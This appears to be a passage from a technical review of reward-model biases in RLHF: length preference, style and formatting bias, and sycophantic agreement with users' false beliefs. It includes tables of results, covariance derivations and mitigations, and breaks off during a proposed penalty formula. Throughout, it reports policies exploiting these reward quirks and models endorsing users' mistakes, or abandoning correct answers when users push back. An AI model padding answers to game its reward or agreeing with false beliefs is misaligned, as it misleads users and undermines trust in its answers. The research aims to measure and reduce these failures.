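A preference for longer answers is the best-studied error that reward models share. Length is easy to count, and policies have tended to write longer answers after RLHF since the early summarisation experiments. Researchers largely dismissed the increase as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement credited to RLHF comes from length alone.

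### Reward gained by writing more

Singhal and colleagues used three public datasets. In WebGPT, human raters made 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Stack consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 pairs of these answers. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with prompts designed to make one worse, for instance by asking for an unhelpful answer.

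For each dataset they trained a reward model and then a policy, both from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted the policy's answers into ranges of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared the average reward before and after training within each range $b$:

$$\text{gain at fixed length} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big),$$

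where $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in that range. Dividing this by the overall gain in reward gives the share that did not come from lengthening.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in the comparisons (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Policy's average length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Policy's average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
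| Share of the gain at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so few answers could be compared. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain that remained at fixed length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so lengthening still accounted for most of the gain on two of the three datasets. Stack is less informative about length because its answers were already near the 256-token limit before training and could not grow much.

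### Training on length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer of length $\ell$ received a reward of $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where the target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the resulting answers with those from the untrained policy.

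| Method | WebGPT win rate | Stack win rate | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues accept that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but length alone does not seem to explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the base policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The researchers hypothesise that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetition is an easy way to lengthen an answer, but the base policy rarely repeats itself, so the penalty discourages repetition and the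 trained policy has to add description instead.

Equal win rates show that a higher win rate after RLHF is poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything subtler than length. The learned reward models may still have measured more than length, since two policies can improve in different ways and win equally often.

### What reduced the lengthening

Changes to the reinforcement learning stage only partly limited the growth in answer length. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, a rescaling of the rewards, and a rule that replaced overlong answers during training. On WebGPT, the versions that trained successfully averaged 120 to 128 tokens, far below the 230 of standard PPO but still above the starting point of 100. None of the four changes beat standard PPO in the simulated comparisons on any dataset, and the length penalty prevented learning on two datasets.

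Changes to the comparisons had larger but less consistent effects. One change was to balance the data by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO in 57% of cases. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

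The researchers also added artificial pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a preferred answer to a different question. The relevant answer always wins these pairs, and it will often be the shorter one because preferred answers tend to be longer. Adding the pairs cut the correlation with length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 without lowering accuracy. But the policy trained on RLCD with this method wrote longer answers than before, and they won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

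### From a slight preference to a strong one

The labels themselves favour longer answers only slightly. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result from Findeis and colleagues, who found that always choosing the longer answer matched about 57% of human choices in two large datasets.

The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly than the labels did. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation $\rho$ between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt. If both are normally distributed, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which can be roughly compared with how often the labels prefer the longer answer.

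| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the labels | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Longer answer scores higher (estimate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Growth in length under PPO | 130% | 27% | 59% |

Some of this increase would occur even with an accurate reward model. Raters' choices are noisy, so they follow a weak preference for length only some of the time, but a reward model that had correctly learned that preference would apply it every time two answers were otherwise equal. However, noise doesn't explain why WebGPT, whose labels favoured length least, produced the reward model whose scores correlated most with length and the policy whose answers lengthened most.

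The likely reason is that length is easy to learn and the other patterns in WebGPT's data are hard. Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in each training pair, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the model had usually favoured the longer answer, including in the overwhelming majority of the pairs it got wrong. Length had therefore become the main basis for its confident predictions. WebGPT's reward model was also the least accurate of the three, at 61.5%, and using a 13-billion-parameter model improved accuracy only marginally.

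Optimisation then multiplies whatever leaning the reward model has. Suppose that reward and length are jointly normal under the base policy, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_\ell$. Ideal KL-regularised training at strength $t$ raises the average length by $t\rho\sigma_r\sigma_\ell$ and uses $t^2\sigma_r^2/2$ nats. Measured in standard deviations, average length therefore rises by

$$\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

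At 8 nats, a correlation of 0.72 lengthens answers by 2.9 standard deviations. The 55.7% preference in WebGPT's labels would correspond to a correlation of about 0.18, and so to a rise of 0.7. (Noise in the labels makes 0.18 an underestimate of what raters wanted.)

The direction of the skew depends on what the labels reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. Optimising against it with PPO did not lengthen the answers. The summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues optimised for factual consistency became too short.

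Length can also grow without any learned preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a policy earned reward by meeting a written list of criteria. Criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt. Judges who did not see the list rated the trained policy above its base version for completeness but below it for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. The evidence comes from a single training run.

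### When longer answers are better

Length carries some information about quality. In one WebGPT example, the task was to pick which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups and gave no explanation. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then used several more sentences to rule out each of the other mixtures. The second answer is longer and better, but most of the extra text doesn't contribute to the improvement.

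In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Bu and colleagues found that two methods of completely removing a reward model's preference for length lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

Problems begin when the policy's answers fall outside the range of lengths that raters compared. The WebGPT policy's answers started well below the dataset's average of 169 tokens, where adding detail plausibly helped, and finished well above it. The RLCD policy's answers ended up about twice as long as those in its comparisons. The reason for an answer's length can also change, since people may write more because they know more, whereas language models can hedge and elaborate when they are unsure. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which such padded answers were less accurate than concise ones. A reward model that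 learned to favour length from well-informed answers will then overrate long answers that are poorly informed.

### Length in policies without a separate reward model

DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, also lengthens answers. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, it raised the length of the average answer from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well answer length predicts the implicit reward. They sampled each DPO policy's answers to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line that predicted $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ from the number of tokens. The line explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and more when a strong penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Both results support their hypothesis that constrained models rely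 on simple features.

One weakness of this measure is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. For answers drawn from the policy itself, each token adds a positive amount on average, so longer answers tend to get a higher total even if training never favoured length. Differences in the measure between model sizes are more informative than its value for any one size.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested Park and colleagues' length-corrected version of DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the decline may even have been worse. If the policy had exploited only length, the correction should have removed the decline. The corrected policy did better when the comparison adjusted for length, but at low KL divergence it did worse than the ordinary one.

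### Measuring which features raise the reward

Length was an obvious feature to check, but finding others requires a broader search. The simplest measure is a feature's reward tilt, which is the mean reward of answers with the feature minus the mean reward of answers without it, on the same prompt. However, features overlap, so eloquent answers might score higher because they are also more helpful.

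Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, adjust for this with a regression:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_f \beta_f\, z_f(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z_f$ is 1 if the answer has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_x$ accounts for everything specific to the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_f$, which they call the feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 19 features in all 160,800 pairs of Bai and colleagues' public dataset.

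The researchers compared two versions of a small open reward model, the first trained on other datasets and the second trained on this dataset as well. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points in the first model and raised it by 2.09 in the second, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence raised the reward by 1.40 points in the first and 0.81 in the second. The second model also rewarded a positive tone. When another language model reworded a sample of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% if the preferred answer became less positive.

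A feature imprint shows which features a reward model rewards, but not whether it should reward them. The method also finds only features that someone has listed. The labelling instructions, in an appendix to an earlier version, *SEAL* (2024), don't include length, so part of the imprint of eloquence or helpfulness could be due to length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate a feature such as jargon, then rewrote it back, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. People, automated judges and reward models then judged the same pairs. The automated judges and reward models chose the version formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%.

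Human judges shared some of these preferences but not others. The reward models' preference for lists mostly matched that of the human majority, with disagreement in roughly 15% of pairs, but for jargon and vagueness they disagreed with the majority in more than half. In the data used to train the reward models, raters had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it, perhaps because jargon often came with expertise. Across the five features studied, the reward models tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. The average correlation between a feature and human choices on the rewritten pairs was −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36.

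### Length and style bias in newer reward models

Developers now filter and balance their comparisons to remove the preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports the correlation between reward and length across 64 answers to the same prompt, for one older reward model and four recent ones.

| Reward model | General requests | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.297 |
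| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.024 |

These correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, but the gap probably overstates how much reward models have improved. The older DeBERTa model also has a fairly low correlation here, which suggests that the choice of prompts and answers explains some of the difference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.611 for DeBERTa and 0.267 for Skywork's Llama model on the RewardBench 2 test suite when answers to different prompts are pooled. Pooled correlations are a poor guide to what optimisation will do, because optimisation only chooses between answers to the same prompt.

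Some newer models err in the opposite direction and penalise length. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school maths problems with correct ones, which were either left at their normal length of about 171 words or expanded to about 477. DeBERTa was at chance with the shorter correct solutions but usually chose the expanded ones. Several recent models did worse when the correct solution was long, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. It is reasonable to give a 477-word solution to a simple problem a lower score, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

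The researchers partly corrected errors in both directions without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity separately over long and short correct answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the model computed its score. In best-of-64 selection on general requests, the average size of the correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

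Style can also mislead reward models in other ways. RM-Bench, a test suite from 2025, includes pairs of answers in which the worse one has the more attractive length or formatting. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the top-ranked reward model chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs when style favoured the better answer, but in 46.6%, less than the 50% expected by chance, when style favoured the worse one.

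Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some individual language models. The recent reward models were no better than DeBERTa in this respect.

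Other preferences are too odd for anyone to have listed in advance. An automated audit of Skywork's Llama model, also described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested 17 candidate features by adding them to answers while keeping the answers the same length. For ten of the features, the reward model scored the altered answers higher while a strong language model acting as judge scored them lower. These features included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit such a preference.

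## Agreement with users who are wrong

Agreement is harder to measure than length because it depends on what the user said, and it is an error only when the user is wrong. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief, whether stated or implied. Many researchers use the word more broadly, to include flattery or taking the user's side on matters of opinion, and some of the evidence concerns those broader senses.

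### Early evidence

Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic documented the behaviour systematically in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test, a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views, and larger models did so more often. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this.

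Most of these opinion questions have no agreed answer, so the test measures deference rather than endorsement of false beliefs. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) added sums that are plainly wrong. Models that otherwise rejected these sums accepted them if the user did. On the original opinion questions, both larger size and instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and suitable responses) made Google's PaLM models agree with the user more. Instruction tuning involves no reward model, so this was an early sign that preference training is not the only source of the behaviour.

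Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more natural conversations. They measured feedback sycophancy (praising a text more when the user says they like it), answer sycophancy (moving a factual answer towards the user's guess) and mimicry sycophancy (repeating a user's mistake, such as the wrong name for a poem's author). All five assistants showed sycophancy, to different degrees. The researchers also asked the assistants "Are you sure?" after an answer, and Claude 1.3 then wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

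To see whether raters encouraged such agreement, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Bai and colleagues' dataset. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and the regression doesn't show which raters would favour when truth and agreement conflict.

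The researchers then optimised against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They applied best-of-n with up to 32 answers and also tracked sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In an appendix, they did the same for an older 52-billion-parameter model with its own reward model.

| | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, Claude 2's reward model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
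| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Rose | No reported rise | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning, older model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose every time. Optimising against the same reward model had opposite effects on mimicry under the two methods, which differed in starting policy and prompts as well as in the kind of optimisation. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

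Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the reward model's input before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. Best-of-n sampling with this addition consistently gave less sycophantic answers than best-of-n sampling without it. The reward model could evidently score truthful answers higher, but did not do so by default.

A last experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no reasons, so the difference in scores may simply reflect the amount of detail. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but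 did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not voiced the misconception themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose the false answer, it was probably because it persuaded them, not because it flattered them.

### The change in behaviour as a covariance

Optimisation makes agreement more common in some cases and rarer in others. Shapira and colleagues derive an account of when each happens from the formula for the ideal policy under KL-regularised training, which reweights the base policy's answers by $e^{t\,r}$.

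Fix a prompt $x$, and let $g(y)$ be any bounded measure of behaviour, for example 1 if answer $y$ endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}$ for an average over the base policy's answers to that prompt. The normalising constant is $Z_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{t r}]$, so the average behaviour after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\, e^{t r}]}{Z_t}.$$

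Now subtract the average before training, written as $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,Z_t / Z_t$ so that both terms have the same denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\, e^{t r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{t r}]}{Z_t} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{t r}\big)}{Z_t}.$$

The numerator is a covariance and $Z_t$ is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{t r}$ among the base policy's answers. This result is exact at every $t$ and holds for any behaviour, including length.

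The result is easier to apply when a behaviour is either present or absent. Let $p$ be the behaviour's probability under the base policy, $m_1$ the average of $e^{t r}$ over answers that have it, and $m_0$ the average over answers that lack it. Training then multiplies the odds of the behaviour, $p/(1-p)$, by $m_1/m_0$.

Under weak optimisation, $e^{t r}$ is close to $1 + t r$ and $Z_t$ is close to 1. The change is then approximately

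$$t\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r) = t\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward tilt, positive if the agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. Since $t$ and $p(1-p)$ are positive, the sign of the tilt alone decides the direction.

Suppose the base policy endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreement adds a constant 0.5 to the reward, with everything else about the two groups' rewards the same. The odds of agreement start at $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$. At $t = 1$, training multiplies them by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, which gives 0.71, or a probability of 41%. At $t = 4$, the factor is $e^{2} = 7.39$ and the probability is 76%. The weak approximation gives 40.5% and 72%, so it works well here even at moderate strength. (These values of $t$ are only illustrative. Bai and colleagues' penalty coefficient of 0.001 would correspond to $t = 1{,}000$, and real training stops far short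 of the ideal policy for that value.)

Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, agreement changes most on prompts where the base policy agrees about half the time. Shapira and colleagues infer that it barely changes when the policy is confident enough in its knowledge to ignore the user. That is true at a given strength, but the odds of agreement still grow by the same factor as they would from any other starting rate. With a tilt of 0.5, a starting rate of 1% becomes 7% at $t = 4$.

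Best-of-n has a matching result. It weights each answer by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of base-policy answers that score no higher. Since these weights average 1, the same subtraction gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; u^{n-1}\big).$$

For $n = 2$, the change in agreement is $p(1-p)(2w-1)$, where $w$ is the chance that a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one. Agreement rises if $w$ is above one half, whatever the winning margins.

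### How rare, extreme scores reverse the direction

Under stronger optimisation, the tilt can wrongly predict whether agreement will become more common. As $t$ grows, the average of $e^{t r}$ depends more and more on the highest scores, so a few high-scoring answers can outweigh a difference in means. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while correcting answers usually have a reward of 0 but occasionally a much higher one. If 5% of the correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0, their mean is 0.15 and the tilt towards agreement is 0.85. Agreement then becomes more common under weak optimisation but nearly disappears when optimisation is strong.

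The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 3. Correcting answers score 0.85 points higher on average, so a developer who checked only the average difference would expect sycophancy to fall.

| Agreement with a false belief | Before training | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tilt of +0.5 | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
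| Tilt of +0.85, a few correcting answers score very high | 30% | 37% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Tilt of −0.85, a few agreeing answers score very high | 30% | 24% | 55% | 98% |

The effect of best-of-n on agreement can also reverse as $n$ grows. In the last case, agreement falls to about 7% at $n = 4$, because most agreeing answers score below any correction. A rare few score above every correction, and with more draws, one of these is likely to turn up and be selected. Agreement is back above 30% from $n = 24$ and reaches 62% at $n = 64$.

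Reversals can happen because the tilt changes as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues prove that at any optimisation strength, the rate at which a behaviour changes equals its covariance with the reward under the current policy, not the base policy. In the last case, training first makes ordinary agreement rarer. The agreeing answers that remain are increasingly the high-scoring ones, until agreement has the higher mean reward. A developer could detect this by remeasuring the tilt during training.

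### How raters' choices create the tilt

Optimisation amplifies a tilt but doesn't create it. To trace it to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one answer, $y_1$, agrees with the user's false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley-Terry training reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, provided that some set of scores can. The difference between two rewards is then the log-odds of the raters' choice, and averaging over mixed pairs gives

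$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

Raters need to choose the agreeing answer in only 62% of mixed pairs to produce a tilt of 0.5. In the worked example, that preference raised agreement from 30% to 76%.

The tilt can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to near-certain losses. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the tilt is −0.09. In practice this matters mainly when raters are close to evenly split. If the ordinary agreeing answers won 80% of the time, the bad ones would have to win less than once in 250,000 comparisons to bring the tilt down to zero.

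Real choices may not fit any set of scores, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The tilt can then differ in sign from the raters' average log-odds, but the difference between the two is limited. If all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ and the reward model's predictions are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average over mixed pairs, the tilt is at least the average log-odds minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. For example, if the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the average error is 2 percentage points and the average log-odds are 0.5, the tilt is at least 0.28.

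Raters could prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user overstates a risk or denies it, so balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate would not remove this bias.

Raters might prefer agreement for at least two reasons. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know that the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared mistakes matter much, reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

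In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured raters' preference for validating answers, taking into account whether the user was right. They used Bai and colleagues' dataset, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

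| Type of claim | Bai and colleagues' data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. But a weak preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Many pairs contained two equally validating answers, but when the answers differed, raters chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If the 59% applied equally to false beliefs, the tilt would be about 0.36, enough to raise agreement from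 30% to about 64% at $t = 4$.

The reward model may also generalise too broadly. Users are often right, so agreement, like length, often accompanies a good answer. A reward model can learn to favour agreement from comparisons where the user was right, then favour it where the user is wrong. Avoiding this error requires distinguishing true claims from false ones, which is much harder than recognising agreement. If this explanation is right, sycophancy could arise even if raters never rewarded agreement with a false belief, and more comparisons where the user is right would not correct it.

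### Measuring the tilt and testing its sign

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt of three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user either tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that support the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first and correct the user.

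Answers that corrected the user had the higher mean reward on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-$n$ to a language model. As $n$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. The tilt had been measured on artificial answers from a different model, so the result is good evidence that the tilt reflects something stable about the prompt and the reward model.

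A single reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. This could also partly explain the mixed results from Claude 2's reward model, since each kind of sycophancy was measured on different prompts. Averaging over many prompts can hide both effects.

Average agreement can also rise when the tilt favours correction on most prompts. Suppose the tilt is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, and training has a strength of $t = 4$. If the policy initially agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, the two effects cancel and the average stays at about 30%. If it starts at 2%, the average more than doubles, to 4.8%, because agreement rises by 11 points on the first group but can fall by at most 2 on the second. Shapira and colleagues found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version it was trained from. This result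 is only loosely connected to their measurements, because they did not train the model themselves.

The main weakness of the measurement is that the two groups of answers can differ in more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that the supportive answers may be more assertive or more positive, and that the study did not control for length or sentiment. These influences may be hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Dubois and colleagues, who found that exploiting a preference for length and exploiting a preference for agreement involve nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A policy they optimised to exploit one preference also exploited the other more. One of the prompt templates that Shapira and colleagues list has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing is not an error. If those prompts count towards the 30% to 40%, the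 share for false beliefs alone may be different.

Similar shares for three reward models also don't prove that the models err on the same prompts. Results from Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models err in the same direction but to very different degrees. For questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer higher, they counted how often a user's wrong suggestion made it score the wrong answer higher instead. This sometimes happened with all five reward models on each of four sets of questions. On a general knowledge test, the rate ranged from 22% for a recent model built on Qwen to 55% for the older DeBERTa model. On school maths, the rates for the same two models were 25% and 87%.

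Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the other half of the mechanism by choosing the direction of the grader's bias. They trained Llama 3.2, a small open model, using grades from a language model that judged answers against written criteria. They searched for 20 values likely to make the grader favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had another language model write one set of criteria promoting it and one promoting its opposite. The instructions for writing the criteria did not mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

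After 10 training steps, the policies trained to promote the values wrongly agreed with users 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.9 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions, so emphasising a positive value doesn't automatically create a tilt. The effect is small, but it shows that a known tilt affects behaviour more as optimisation continues.

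### Sycophancy before preference training

The covariance result explains how preference training changes a policy, but not how sycophantic the policy was to begin with. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured that starting level in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test used a version of Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, and another counted how often a model gave up a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user objected.

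| Test and model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Matches the user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Matches the user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Gives up a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
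| Gives up a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The third test covered advice on personal problems and counted answers that validated users or avoided giving them direct guidance. Across the nine combinations of test and model, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. The largest rise after instruction tuning was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's score on opinions. It came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use human preferences.

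This is strong evidence against blaming everything on raters, but it is compatible with the amplification mechanism. A model that already agrees most of the time has little room to agree more. A tilt of 0.5 at $t = 4$ adds 46 percentage points to a starting rate of 30%, but only 7 to a rate of 92%. The preference data also leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity that tracks agreement, and in all three families the preferred answers lay further along it than the rejected ones.

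Two features of the models limit what the result can show about reward models. Their developers trained them on preferences with DPO or a variant of it, not by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. Much of the instruction-tuning data also came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training. Raters' preferences may therefore have already influenced the models during instruction tuning, and Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

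### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers could obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

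$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

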